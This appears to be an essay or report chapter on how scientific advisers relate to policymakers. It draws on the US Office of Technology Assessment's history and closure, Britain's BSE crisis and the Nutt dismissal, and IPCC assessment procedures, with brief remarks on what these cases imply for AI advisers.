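If values enter this early, it is not obvious where an adviser's job should stop. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, found that scientific advisory committees at American regulators had no fixed line between science and policy to follow. Regulators, companies and campaigners argued over which questions were scientific, because the answer affected who got to decide them. Outsiders find it harder to challenge a disputed judgement when a regulator calls it "science", so people who dislike the judgement have a reason to call it "policy".

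In Jasanoff's account, the most successful committees engaged with policy. They and the regulators left room to negotiate the boundary between science and policy, and the committees' conclusions then carried the authority of science. The aim was what she called *serviceable truth*, knowledge that is scientifically acceptable and good enough to support a decision without making people at risk wait for unattainable certainty.

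The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans objected to this general approach in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). They argued that scholars had become good at showing how experts gain authority but could no longer explain why anyone should prefer an expert's judgement. They wanted to treat expertise as something people really have, and to separate the technical part of a dispute from the political part. Jasanoff replied that deciding which part is technical is already political. She has also acknowledged that people associate her field with relativism. Her answer, according to Doubleday and Wilsdon in *Future Directions for Scientific Advice in Whitehall* (2013), is that advisers in a democracy should be no more exempt from criticism than judges are from the law.

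The missile-defence inquiry gives each side some support. The committee treated the survival of the missiles as a professional question and mostly left out whether Safeguard would work. That choice helped one party to the dispute, much as Jasanoff would expect. But whether Wohlstetter had assumed that 15% of failures could not be replaced was a question of fact, and Rathjens got it wrong. Advisers can cleanly separate some questions from policy, even if not all of them.

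### Pielke's four roles

Roger Pielke Jr.'s *The Honest Broker* (2007) gives advisers more practical guidance by describing four roles they can choose from. The chemical example illustrates these roles most clearly.

- A *pure scientist* publishes research on the chemical and takes no part in the decision.
- A *science arbiter* answers factual questions from the minister, such as how likely the chemical is to cause cancer.
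- An *issue advocate* argues for a particular policy, such as a ban.
- An *honest broker* might offer the minister a ban, a limit on use, warning labels or more testing, with the likely results of each.

Pielke thinks the pure scientist and the science arbiter are useful when people broadly agree on what they want and the science is fairly certain. When people disagree about values or the science is uncertain, an adviser has to choose between advocacy and honest brokering. Pielke regards open advocacy as a normal part of democracy. He objects to *stealth advocacy*, in which an adviser claims to be reporting only the science while using it to argue for a policy. People then argue about the science instead of the policy, and Pielke fears that scientists lose public trust as a result. Researchers have since tested this claim about trust in experiments.

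John Foster came close to stealth advocacy in 1970, when the administration wanted money to expand Safeguard. He told senators that a panel of scientists, more of them against Safeguard than for it, had followed his instruction to put politics aside and had reported that the equipment would do the job the Pentagon wanted. Two members, Sidney Drell and Marvin Goldberger, wrote to deny that the panel had supported the Pentagon's case. Primack and von Hippel write in their chapter on the dispute in *Advising or Legitimizing* that the Pentagon released the panel's report a month after the two men testified. The report stated that a more cost-effective defence of the Minutemen was possible. Foster was openly defending his department's programme, but he disguised the panel's view as a neutral technical endorsement.

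Inductive risk makes Pielke's distinction harder to apply. If even a science arbiter's answer depends partly on values, an opponent can accuse almost any adviser of stealth advocacy. Pielke's category is most useful when the adviser could have disclosed a particular assumption and didn't, such as the assumed cost of harm in the chemical example, and much less useful as a charge about motives. Doty thought the society's committee had entered a doctrinal dispute "intentionally or unintentionally", and the effect on senators would have been the same either way.

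The honest broker has a related problem, because somebody must decide which options to include. Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown raised this objection in *Inductive Risk, Deferred Decisions, and Climate Science Advising* (2017) to a similar proposal, that climate scientists should map out policy pathways and leave politicians to choose. They argued that experts make too many value judgements in mapping the pathways to hand them all over to politicians.

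Leaving out an option can do more damage than getting a number wrong. Garwin thought the main weakness of defence analysis was that it studied one or a few alternatives in great depth and completely neglected others. In the Safeguard debate, the neglected option was a cheaper defence designed specifically for the silos. Opponents had recommended it, and Garwin believed the Pentagon would have accepted it years earlier if it had not been committed to promoting Safeguard.

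Pielke (2013), in *Letter from America*, argues that a body that brokers options needs a wider range of expertise than one that arbitrates scientific questions, almost certainly including economists and other social scientists. He also wants each body's mandate to make clear which of these jobs it has. Britain's Migration Advisory Committee, for example, answers only the specific questions that ministers put to it, using established methods. Its advice has been hotly debated, but Pielke knew of no serious challenge to its legitimacy. A group with varied expertise can still miss an option, but it is less likely to than a single adviser or a department promoting its own policy.

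Doty proposed a different protection for Congress, in which other experts would question the witnesses. Early in its two-year term, each committee would work out which major issues were likely to come up, then hire a small, balanced group of scientists. The scientists would agree not to speak publicly on those issues. They could question witnesses, demand written answers and give the committee a summary afterwards. Doty rejected full courtroom procedure because it would be far too slow and would push the two sides further apart. An afternoon of such questioning by scientists would probably have brought out the importance of the 500 missiles. It would not have produced agreement on Safeguard, since some differences of judgement, Doty thought, come down to whether a person is hopeful or suspicious by nature.

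## The Office of Technology Assessment and the congressional offices that survived it

The Office of Technology Assessment was the US Congress's own source of science advice from 1974 until 1995, when it closed after Congress decided to stop funding it. It produced about 750 reports and papers on subjects from generic drugs to missile defence. Three other offices that advise Congress survived, which allows a comparison of advisers who had the same client.

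### Why Congress wanted its own advisers

In the early 1960s Congress was approving a fast-growing research budget with very little scientific advice. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees too often relied on testimony from the scientists who had devised a programme and would spend its money. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995) concludes that Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment mainly because it wanted technical advice independent of the president. The disputes over the supersonic transport and missile defence gave members fresh examples of the problem.

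Emilio Daddario, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee on science, also had the broader aim of getting Congress to practise *technology assessment*, the study of a technology's likely good and bad effects, especially on the environment, before they occur.

Some people thought this meant regulation. Larry Ruff, an economist, told the subcommittee that no committee could work out the effects of even past technologies, and that Congress should charge polluters a fee instead. Critics in industry spoke of "technology arrestment" and "technology harassment". Daddario denied any plan to regulate, and supporters began to describe the office mainly as a source of information.

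In February 1972, when the House debated the bill to create the office, opponents complained about cost and duplication. H.R. Gross, an Iowa Republican, called it "one more boondoggling board" and asked why the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, couldn't hire the few people needed. Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican, replied that the auditors examined programmes only afterwards, when it was too late to change the decision.

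Lester Jayson, the head of what is now the Congressional Research Service, had already told Congress that either existing agency could do the work more cheaply. But he also acknowledged that any important assessment was sure to be controversial, and that the research service had no experience defending its work against people who wanted to suppress it.

The original bill let the president appoint four of the office's eleven board members. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, argued that the president would effectively control seven, and persuaded the House to fill the board with members of Congress instead. The House then passed the bill by 256 to 118. Democrats voted 180 to 39 in favour, and Republicans split almost evenly, 76 for and 79 against. Nixon signed it in October 1972, three months before he abolished the White House's science advisory system.

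### How the office worked

A board of six senators and six representatives governed the office, with three members of each party from each chamber. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate every two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. The board appointed a director for up to six years and could dismiss the director early.

Most studies began with a request from the chair of a committee, who could also ask on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. The board could also request studies, as could the director after consulting the board, but ordinary members of Congress could not.

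Staff and contractors then did the analysis, with help from an outside panel of experts and people with a stake in the subject. The report set out several policy options and the likely consequences of each, but did not recommend one. The office could publish its work unless the material was secret or the board withheld it. In 1995, twelve years before Pielke's book, Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, called the office an "honest broker", and it fits Pielke's definition of the term well.

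The office was cheap by government standards. Its budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to about $22 million in 1995, less than 1% of what Congress spent on itself. From 1985 the law limited it to 143 permanent employees, and contractors brought the total to about 200 in the early 1990s.

### From early warning to answering requests

The board weakened Daddario's plan almost immediately. The law had created an advisory council of outside experts, which the board was supposed to consult before choosing subjects. But the board's first chairman, Senator Edward Kennedy, wanted a study of generic drugs to help settle a dispute between manufacturers and government experts. The council was not due to meet for another month, so the board went ahead without it, and Daddario, by then the office's first director, agreed. The council's chairman, Harold Brown, resigned in 1975 over its shrinking role.

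Daddario left in 1977. *Demand is the Hard Part* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) recounts that in the same year a newspaper columnist accused Kennedy of taking over the office, the board's Republican vice chair quit, and appropriators cut the budget. Some board members had their own aides working inside the office.

The second director, Russell Peterson, was a former governor of Delaware and an active environmentalist. He listed subjects that the office considered important, hoping to bring facts and ideas to Congress before anyone asked. The board disliked this independence, and Peterson left after barely a year. Kunkle writes that the office was nearly eliminated as a result. But the dispute over Kennedy had already endangered the office, so Peterson's list was probably not the only cause.

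John Gibbons, a physicist who took over the office in 1979, asked committees each year what they needed and tried to keep it out of partisan fights. The board stopped interfering in hiring and the choice of panels. The office became more trusted, but it had largely given up the job of warning Congress about problems nobody had asked about. An AI adviser that only answers questions would have the same limitation.

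In 1984 the office published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter that was sceptical of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against ballistic missiles. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper, and the administration accused the office of revealing secrets. Gibbons chose three analysts to review the paper. They advised against withdrawing it, and the office refused the Pentagon's request. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objected that all three were unsympathetic to missile defence.

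Kunkle reports that the accusation about secrets did not hold up, and that the office afterwards mostly avoided contentious subjects. But its missile-defence work was still contentious in 1988, when Senator Jesse Helms called it "pernicious and distorted".

### Why Congress closed it

In the 1994 elections Republicans won the House for the first time in 40 years, after promising to cut committee staff by a third. They also won the Senate. The new Speaker, Newt Gingrich, was looking for an agency to eliminate.

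Graves and Schuman (2020), in *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, give three reasons why Republican leaders chose to cut the Office of Technology Assessment. The cut was a useful symbol, which they consider by far the most important reason, Republicans resented the office's work on missile defence, and Republicans thought its staff leaned left. Graves and Schuman wanted Congress to build a new office, so they had some reason to prefer an explanation that didn't blame the old one's work, but the evidence mostly supports them.

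The best evidence comes from the Heritage Foundation, which had attacked Carter's paper. Its representative, David Mason, told appropriators in April 1995 that the office did "good work and useful work" and could be a model for other agencies. He still wanted Congress to abolish it, because that would give Republicans the moral authority to make big cuts elsewhere in government.

Suspicion of bias probably made the office an easier target, but it was probably not the main reason for closing it. Some conservatives believed the office was biased. Donald Lambro's 1980 book *Fat City* complained that many of its reports concerned Kennedy's favourite subjects and always agreed with his views. Yet the office lasted another eleven years after the 1984 dispute, and its inflation-adjusted budget did not peak until 1992. Republicans may only have been waiting until they had the votes to close it. But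 several Republicans, including Houghton and Senators Charles Grassley and Ted Stevens, defended the office, and Mason's testimony suggests that even a Republican who admired its work could want it closed.

The complaint that reports were slow was fair. Studies normally took 18 months to two years, and each Congress lasts only two years. The office's last director, Roger Herdman, admitted that reports sometimes lagged behind legislation, but told the New York Times that researchers gave interim reports or testimony when asked. *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary 1995) also reports that Robert Walker, the new chairman of the House Science Committee, criticized some studies for coming out after members had written the laws. Walker had said in December 1994 that the office would need to produce shorter studies to survive, but Congress closed it without trying that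 change.

The argument about duplication is weaker. Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill in the House, said that Congress's research service and auditors had scientists who could do the same work, but the bill also cut both agencies. Grassley pointed out that 58% of the office's staff had doctorates, compared with 4% of the auditors'. The office's closure also left a large gap that the auditors were slow to fill. They did not publish a technology assessment of their own until 2002, and had published only 16 by April 2020.

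Houghton proposed a compromise that would have cut the office's budget by about a third and moved the office into the research service. The Librarian of Congress, whose library includes the research service, opposed the move, and the Senate Appropriations Committee said it would substantially harm the service. The final law gave the office only enough money to shut down. Some Democrats supported the closure too. Harry Reid called the office "a luxury" that would be nice to have if Congress had more money.

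### Does serving many masters make advisers neutral?

The political scientist Bruce Bimber argued in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* that whether experts who work closely with politicians end up taking sides depends on how many people or groups they answer to.

An adviser who serves one president has a strong reason to be loyal, as Lee DuBridge showed by defending the supersonic transport after opposing it in private. An office that serves Congress answers to members who disagree. If it writes a report to help one committee chair pass a bill, it offends the bill's opponents, who may sit on its board or vote on its budget. Writing something both sides can use is safer. In Bimber's theory, such an office stays neutral to survive, even if its staff have opinions. If that is right, a two-party board would give an AI adviser's operators a reason to keep it neutral that a single leader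 would not.

The office's history fits the theory fairly well. It was in most danger when it seemed to belong to one senator, and it recovered when Gibbons and the board put some distance between the politicians and the analysis. Supporters said both sides often quoted its reports in debates.

The office's masters were not equally powerful, however. Democrats controlled the House for the office's first two decades, so the House committee chairs who requested studies were all Democrats. A report can be fair to both parties even if only one of them wanted the question studied. Lambro's complaint about Kennedy was partly about the choice of subjects, and balanced reports would not have resolved that objection.

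Analysts can be neutral between parties and still make the value judgements described by Rudner and Douglas. In a report for the Wilson Center, Richard Sclove criticised the office for sometimes giving the impression that policy analysis can be objective. Its analysts had to decide which effects of a technology were worth studying and how to compare them.

After the office lost its funding, Gibbons suggested a different problem with neutrality: "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." The office's supporters told Leary that it had tried so hard to be neutral, and had so little contact with most members, that the new Republican chairmen barely knew it. *Demand is the Hard Part* similarly argues that the office closed because too few members used it. In Cash and colleagues' terms, the office had credibility and legitimacy but never relevance.

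That goes too far, because committees asked for more studies than the office could carry out. Grassley also credited it with saving $368 million on a plan to buy computers for the Social Security Administration. A more accurate criticism is that the office was relevant to few people. Its best-known Republican defenders knew it well. Grassley had been on the board since 1987, Stevens had served on it for 18 years, and Houghton was due to become its chairman. This suggests that the office could win over members of either party who worked with it. Most members never did, mainly because the rules, which had little to do with neutrality, didn't let them request studies.

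### The offices that survived

The congressional offices that outlasted the Office of Technology Assessment were also supposed to be neutral, which is another reason to doubt that neutrality led to its closure. The staff figures for these offices come from Graves and Schuman.

| Office | Main work | Who it mainly serves | Staff in 1994 | Staff in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment | Long studies of technology | Committees | About 200, with contractors | Closed |
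| Congressional Budget Office | Budget forecasts and the cost of bills | Committees | 218 | 235 |
| Government Accountability Office (the General Accounting Office until 2004) | Audits of government programmes | Committees, plus work that laws require | 4,572 | 2,989 |
| Congressional Research Service | Briefings and answers to questions | Every member and committee | 835 | 609 |

The most useful comparison is with the Congressional Budget Office, which was almost the same size as the Office of Technology Assessment and also mainly served committees. Since 1974 the law has required the budget office to estimate the cost of most bills that committees approve, whereas no bill ever had to wait for a technology assessment. Members rely on the cost estimates to enforce spending limits, so Congress could not have closed the budget office without changing its budget procedure or finding another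 source of estimates. In March 1995, while Republicans were planning to close the technology office, Congress gave the budget office the additional job of estimating what bills would cost states and businesses.

The research service has no comparable role in passing bills, but it also survived, though with fewer staff. Any member can ask it a question, so abolishing it would inconvenience all of them.

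Legal duties protect some of the Government Accountability Office's work more than the rest. In June 2025 its head, Gene Dodaro, warned that if Congress made the cuts that House Republicans were planning, the office would immediately stop the work that committees had requested and move those staff to work that the law required. It would also reduce its investment in science and technology (quoted in Duffany, 2025, *Bring back the OTA*).

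Politicians still threatened the whole budget of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), despite its legal duties. Roll Call's *House subcommittee advances Legislative Branch spending bill* (2025) reported that House Republicans wanted to cut it by nearly half, and that Democrats called this retribution for the GAO's finding that President Trump had illegally withheld money. The House Appropriations chairman, Tom Cole, said instead that the GAO had not been responsive enough to the majority, according to Roll Call's *House appropriators approve Legislative Branch bill with GAO cuts* (2025). A Senate committee rejected the cut, and it did not become law.

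In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee tried again to cut the Government Accountability Office's budget. It voted 34 to 28 for a bill that would give the office $611.9 million, $200 million less than it had, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill* (2026).

A fixed place in procedure therefore seems to make an office harder to abolish, but it doesn't protect unwelcome findings. Four offices are too few to show how much each protection matters. The budget office also produces numbers that members can use against each other, which may have helped it as much as the law did.

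### The auditors' technology unit

In 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) set up its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team, which now does the work most like that of the closed Office of Technology Assessment. By September 2025 the team had published nearly 40 technology assessments. It also advises members and their staff, looks for technologies that could matter within ten years, and writes short explainers, including a two-page one on AI agents. *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years* (Will, 2026) reports that GAO's plan for 2027 to 2032 includes several goals on AI.

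However, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) describes the team as lacking a stable basis in law. The commission drafted a bill to authorise the team for ten years at $13.4 million a year, and in July 2026 it was still publicly seeking sponsors in Congress. Until this bill or a similar one passes, the team's work is the kind Dodaro said the auditors would have to cut back.

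### Attempts to bring the office back

Congress stopped funding the office but never repealed the 1972 law, so it could reopen the office by funding it again. The House approved $6 million in 2019, but the final spending law left the money out. Bills to update the office failed in three successive Congresses. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for $6 million again.

Supporters made more progress in late 2026 but still had no money. On 29 October, four Democrats and the California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced a bill to replace the old office with a Congressional Office of Technology. Its lead sponsor, Mark Takano, said in U.S. Representative Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026) that Congress "cannot continue flying blind", a phrase Mosher had used in the 1972 debate.

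Three weeks later, organisations on the left and right asked congressional leaders for $20 million to restart the office. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter* (2026) argues that the auditors and the research service do useful work but can't replace the office.

The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The next House may be more receptive, since most supporters of revival have been Democrats and FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026) names the Democrat Zoe Lofgren as the expected leader of the House science committee.

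The bill tries to fix the old office's slowness by requiring answers to questions within two weeks (Will, 2026, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*). Kunkle warned in 1995 that if the office produced only quick answers, it would be hard to explain why Congress needed both it and the research service. That is even harder now that any member can get a quick answer from a chatbot. The new office would have a better case for its budget if it also kept the slower work of bringing together people who disagree to examine the options.

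## Openness after failure: mad cow disease, drug policy and climate assessment, 1988–2014

The Office of Technology Assessment published its reasoning along with its findings. British advisory committees in the 1980s mostly met in private, and the public usually heard about their work from ministers. That arrangement failed badly over mad cow disease, and Britain spent the next two decades writing rules to make scientific advice more open.

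### How "appears remote" became "very remote"

In 1986 British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle that newspapers called mad cow disease. It spread through feed containing the remains of infected animals. In April 1988 the government appointed a working party under the Oxford zoologist Richard Southwood to advise on the risk to animals and people. None of its four members specialised in diseases of this type.

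The working party relied heavily on an analogy with scrapie, a disease similar to BSE. Scrapie had been present in British sheep for more than 200 years, and there was no evidence that people had ever caught it. The working party concluded that the risk of BSE reaching humans "appears remote", but added that if this was wrong, the implications would be "extremely serious".

Ministers published the report in February 1989 with a written answer to Parliament, recorded in Hansard, the official record. They first repeated that the risk "appears remote", but called it "very remote" when explaining the government's own plans. They also repeated the report's warning about being wrong, but now described the implications as only "serious". Together these changes made a provisional judgement sound much more like an assurance, though neither was a lie and anyone could have checked the answer against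 the report that day.

The precautions were also oddly stricter for babies than for adults. The working party suggested that manufacturers keep cattle brain, spinal cord, spleen and intestines out of baby food, and the government decided to make this compulsory. But the working party didn't think the risk justified even a label on other foods containing brain or spleen. Ministers banned these tissues from all human food in November 1989, while continuing to insist that beef was safe.

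The following May, after a cat died of a similar disease, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. The cat's death gave reason to doubt the analogy with scrapie, because it suggested that BSE could infect other species.

On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that doctors had found a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, in ten people. The government's advisers thought the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE, or mad cow disease, before the 1989 ban. The European Union banned British beef exports a week later. The new disease has since killed 178 people in Britain.

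### What the Phillips inquiry found

Lord Phillips, a senior judge, led a three-year public inquiry that cost £26 million. Its report, published in October 2000, found that the government had not lied. Ministers and officials believed the risk was remote and were preoccupied with preventing an overreaction. The inquiry called their campaign of reassurance a mistake. When the government's message changed in 1996, people felt betrayed and stopped trusting what it told them about risk.

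Secrecy also did practical damage. In the first half of 1987 the agriculture ministry restricted information about the new disease, which made it harder for vets to recognise and report cases. Later, ministers played down the importance of the 1989 ban, and slaughterhouses were careless about removing the banned tissues. Candour is therefore important even apart from public trust, because people who carry out a precaution need to know why it matters.

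The inquiry also heard evidence that officials had tried to influence the advice. Southwood testified that before the working party began, the ministry's top official, Derek Andrews, said he hoped its recommendations would not increase public spending. Andrews disputed this and said there was no record of it, according to Farmers Weekly's *BSE Inquiry* (1998). Whichever man remembered correctly, if an adviser softens a finding to suit the ministry's budget or avoid alarming the public, and doesn't say so, readers will mistake it for a purely scientific judgment. Phillips recommended that committees not water down their risk assessments for fear of causing alarm, and that they not normally choose between policies when the choice depends on matters outside their expertise.

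It is harder to say how much blame the advisers deserved. Phillips thought the working party should have explained that it wanted all reasonable precautions in case it was wrong. *The Phillips report on BSE and vCJD*, an editorial published a week after the inquiry's report, put more of the blame on the government. It accused ministers of wrongly pushing expert committees into a prominent public role in policy-making, and especially of manipulating the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee, which had taken over as the main source of advice on BSE.

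Italy had a similar failure in 2009. Small earthquakes had alarmed the city of L'Aquila, and an amateur forecaster was predicting a large one. An official told residents to relax with a glass of wine, and a few days later an earthquake killed about 300 people. A court sentenced the official and six scientists to six years in prison for misleading the public. Pielke thinks residents were reassured partly because the experts wanted to discredit the amateur. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014, but the case shows how experts who reasonably object to a bad forecast can end up promising safety without justification.

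### The British reforms

Some of the reforms began before Phillips reported. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, listed several of them in its response to the government.

- In 1997 the government issued its first guidelines on the use of scientific advice in policy, and it revised them in July 2000.
- In 2000 the Food Standards Agency took over food safety from the agriculture ministry, which had also been responsible for helping farmers. The law gave the agency power to publish its advice. Its board meets in the open unless there is a particular reason not to.
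- In July 2000 the government reviewed how its food safety committees handled risk.
- In 2001 it issued a code of practice for scientific advisory committees, which it revised in 2007, 2011 and 2021.

The government's first response to Phillips also accepted that openness "cannot succeed unless it is fully prepared to acknowledge uncertainty" (Farmers Weekly, *BSE report sparks openness pledge*). Its full response in September 2001 put openness and uncertainty in the same chapter (Hansard, 2001). Acknowledging uncertainty was the more important lesson, since the Southwood report had been public from the start but ministers had talked as if it contained no doubt.

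The 2021 version of the *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* says that the guidelines apply whether advice comes from in-house experts or from "external individuals or bodies". That wording covers human advisers inside and outside a department, but it does not clearly cover a department's chatbot.

### The dismissal of David Nutt

The BSE reforms dealt with advice that ministers had softened or hidden. In 2009 the government faced a complaint that an adviser was too open.

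David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist, chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs. British law sorts illegal drugs into three classes, with the heaviest penalties for Class A. The home secretary must consult the council before reclassifying a drug but need not follow its advice. Ministers had recently rejected that advice twice, moving cannabis up to Class B when the council wanted to leave it in Class C, and keeping ecstasy in Class A when the council wanted to move it down.

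In January 2009 Nutt published an article comparing ecstasy with horse riding. He estimated that riding caused serious harm about once in 350 outings, and ecstasy about once in 10,000 uses. The home secretary, Jacqui Smith, reprimanded him. That July he gave a lecture at King's College London. According to a news story reposted by CannabisNI, the lecture attracted attention only in October, when the college's crime centre published a briefing on it. Nutt said cannabis carried only a "relatively small risk" of psychotic illness, and that people who wanted to reclassify ecstasy had "won the intellectual argument".

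Smith's successor, Alan Johnson, dismissed Nutt on 30 October. "I cannot have public confusion between scientific advice and policy," Johnson wrote in a letter quoted in *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary* (Corbyn, 2009). Johnson also rejected the horse-riding comparison as political rather than scientific. He wrote to the Guardian that few children in his constituency were in danger of falling off a horse, while thousands were at risk from drug addiction.

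Nutt and Johnson could both be right, because they were partly talking about different quantities. Nutt was comparing the risk each time someone rides a horse or takes ecstasy, and Johnson was thinking of how many people drugs might harm in total over the years. The Institute of Alcohol Studies' *Prof David Nutt sacked from Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs* defended the comparison, arguing that people tend to overlook how likely a harm is and that a familiar activity helps them judge it. But the comparison leaves out addiction, and choosing which harms to count is a value judgement of the kind Heather Douglas described.

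Two council members resigned within days. The other 28 met on 10 November (Corbyn, 2009, *Outrage over drug adviser's dismissal*). Johnson and the council then issued a statement calling their discussions "very constructive", but three more members left (CannabisNI, *Three more members of the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs*). The Liberal Democrat MP Evan Harris said it took "a certain kind of ineptitude" to be rewarded with five resignations (*Scientific advisors lash out at the government*).

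### May an adviser criticise policy in public?

Johnson argued that nobody could be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy. His concern was reasonable, because some listeners will think the government is speaking when the chair of an official council speaks. Voters can't remove an adviser the way they can remove a home secretary, and a minister may find it hard to talk frankly with someone who will attack the resulting policy in a lecture.

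Pielke largely agrees. He argues that an adviser who dislikes a decision can, like any other government employee, accept it quietly, seek change from within, speak out and take the consequences, or perhaps resign. In 2012 a House of Lords committee proposed giving chief scientific advisers guaranteed access to ministers, seats on departmental boards and their own budgets. Pielke warned that advisers with a formal part in decisions would become unaccountable decision-makers, and that there would be more cases like Nutt's.

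The weakness in this argument is that council members were not government employees, since, as BMJ's *Scientists protest against proposals on advisory group membership* pointed out, advisers like these come from outside the government. Nutt was a university professor giving an academic lecture, and the council's views on cannabis and ecstasy were already public. It is also unclear what harm the confusion did, since a newspaper reader could hardly have mistaken Nutt's opinion for Johnson's.

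The strongest reason to protect advisers comes from the BSE case. If a committee chair can lose the job for describing the evidence in a way that embarrasses a minister, the next chair has a reason to describe it more gently, and the public won't know. That seems worse than some confusion about who speaks for the government. This reason applies more strongly to Nutt's statements about how harmful drugs are than to his remark about who had won the argument over ecstasy, which was closer to a view on policy.

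More than 50 senior scientists proposed principles on independence, and the government published its own version in March 2010. An early government draft had called for ministers and advisers to work towards a "shared position", which many scientists opposed. The government dropped that phrase from the final *Principles of scientific advice to government*, under which advisers were to respect the government's democratic mandate and recognise that science is only part of the evidence ministers must consider. In return, advisers were to be free from political interference. They could publish their research and communicate their advice publicly, "including when it appears to be inconsistent with government policy" (full text published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023).

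Under the principles, ministers were also meant to explain publicly why they had rejected advice, and normally to meet a committee's chair before doing so. This rule is useful because it makes the minister's own values visible. But the government kept a clause telling both sides not to "undermine mutual trust", without specifying who decides when someone has. A minister in Johnson's position could still have cited it. Research Professional News' *Government updates guidance for science advisory committees* (2011) reports that Harris, who helped to write the principles, was unhappy with the published version more than a year later. The 2011 revision of the code of practice added guidance on how often committee chairs should meet ministers, which might at least bring out disagreements before they reached the newspapers.

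### How the climate panel writes a summary

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change handles the relationship between scientists and politicians differently, by involving governments in its assessments. The United Nations' environment and weather agencies created it in 1988. It assesses published research and does none of its own. Each report goes through the same steps.

1. Governments agree an outline and nominate experts, and the panel's elected scientific leaders choose the authors.
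2. The authors write a first draft, and other experts review it.
3. Experts and governments both review a second draft, together with a draft summary for policymakers. Review editors check that the authors have dealt properly with the comments.
4. Governments comment once more on the summary.
5. Delegates and authors meet, usually for several days, and go through the summary line by line. A sentence stays only if no government maintains an objection, and the authors can refuse wording that contradicts the chapters.

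Governments have a lot of influence over what the summary includes but very little over the full report, because they formally accept its chapters without negotiating them line by line.

A government can't easily dismiss a summary it has approved, but the approval process also lets governments remove material. In Berlin in April 2014, delegates cut charts that grouped countries' emissions by national income. Some developing countries feared that rich ones would use the groupings against them in treaty negotiations. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had led the chapter on international cooperation, complained that the document should be called a summary *by* policymakers. The charts remained in the longer report, so anyone could see what the delegates had cut, but ministers who read only the summary would not have known to look.

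Scientists who seek consensus can also leave out what they cannot agree on. The panel's 2007 report projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but this range excluded any future acceleration in the flow of ice sheets because the scientists could not agree on how to estimate it. The summary disclosed the exclusion, but a reader who remembered only the numbers would have thought the upper limit firmer than it was. In Doubleday and Wilsdon's collection, the geographer Mike Hulme asked whether an assessment needs consensus to be authoritative.

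### A scale for uncertainty

The panel gives ordinary words fixed numerical meanings. These are the main terms:

| Term | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The scale lets readers follow how a judgement changes. In 2001 the panel called it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. In 2007 it called this "very likely", and in 2013 it called it "extremely likely" that human influence was the main cause. These terms allowed for a chance of error of up to about a third, a tenth and a twentieth respectively.

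A separate scale, from very low to very high *confidence*, describes how good the evidence is and how far experts agree about it. Authors use it when they can't justify a probability. A coin toss and an unstudied disease might both get a probability of 50%, but someone deciding whether to pay for more research would want to know whether that figure reflected good evidence or a lack of it.

This is close to what Richard Jeffrey wanted from scientists, and it would have made the Southwood report harder to distort. A minister can change "appears remote" to "very remote" unnoticed, but changing 5% to 1% would be obvious. The words still mislead without the numbers. In 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that people read "very likely" as a much lower probability than the panel intended, and that printing the numbers beside the words helped.

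### The Himalayan glacier error

A likelihood scale doesn't help if the evidence behind a claim is missing. A chapter on Asia in the IPCC's 2007 report gave a "very high" likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035, "and perhaps sooner". Many of these glaciers are hundreds of metres thick. The glaciologist J. Graham Cogley and three colleagues later calculated that the glaciers would have had to melt about 25 times faster than in recent decades to disappear by then.

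The chapter cited a 2005 report by the environmental group WWF, which had taken the date from a 1999 *New Scientist* article based on an interview with an Indian glaciologist. The date may also come partly from a 1996 study that projected a large shrinkage of the world's glaciers outside the polar regions by 2350. Software that counted the chapter, the WWF report and the article as three sources in agreement would have missed that all three traced back to the same interview.

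Reviewers had two chances to stop the error. One expert pointed out that some large glaciers in the region seemed to be growing, and the Japanese government asked how certain the claim was. The authors kept the claim, and the review editors did not make them justify it. Most of the panel's glacier specialists were working on a different volume, which did not contain the mistake. The claim also did not appear in the summary for policymakers, so governments did not examine it in their line-by-line review.

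In November 2009, an Indian government paper questioned the alarm over the glaciers. The panel's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, made matters worse by calling the paper "voodoo science". That same month, hackers released emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, which gave the panel's opponents much else to use against it. The panel admitted the glacier error in January 2010.

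### The 2010 review

Pachauri and the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine the panel's procedures. The council reported in August 2010 that the assessment process had been successful overall but the panel had to reform its management fundamentally.

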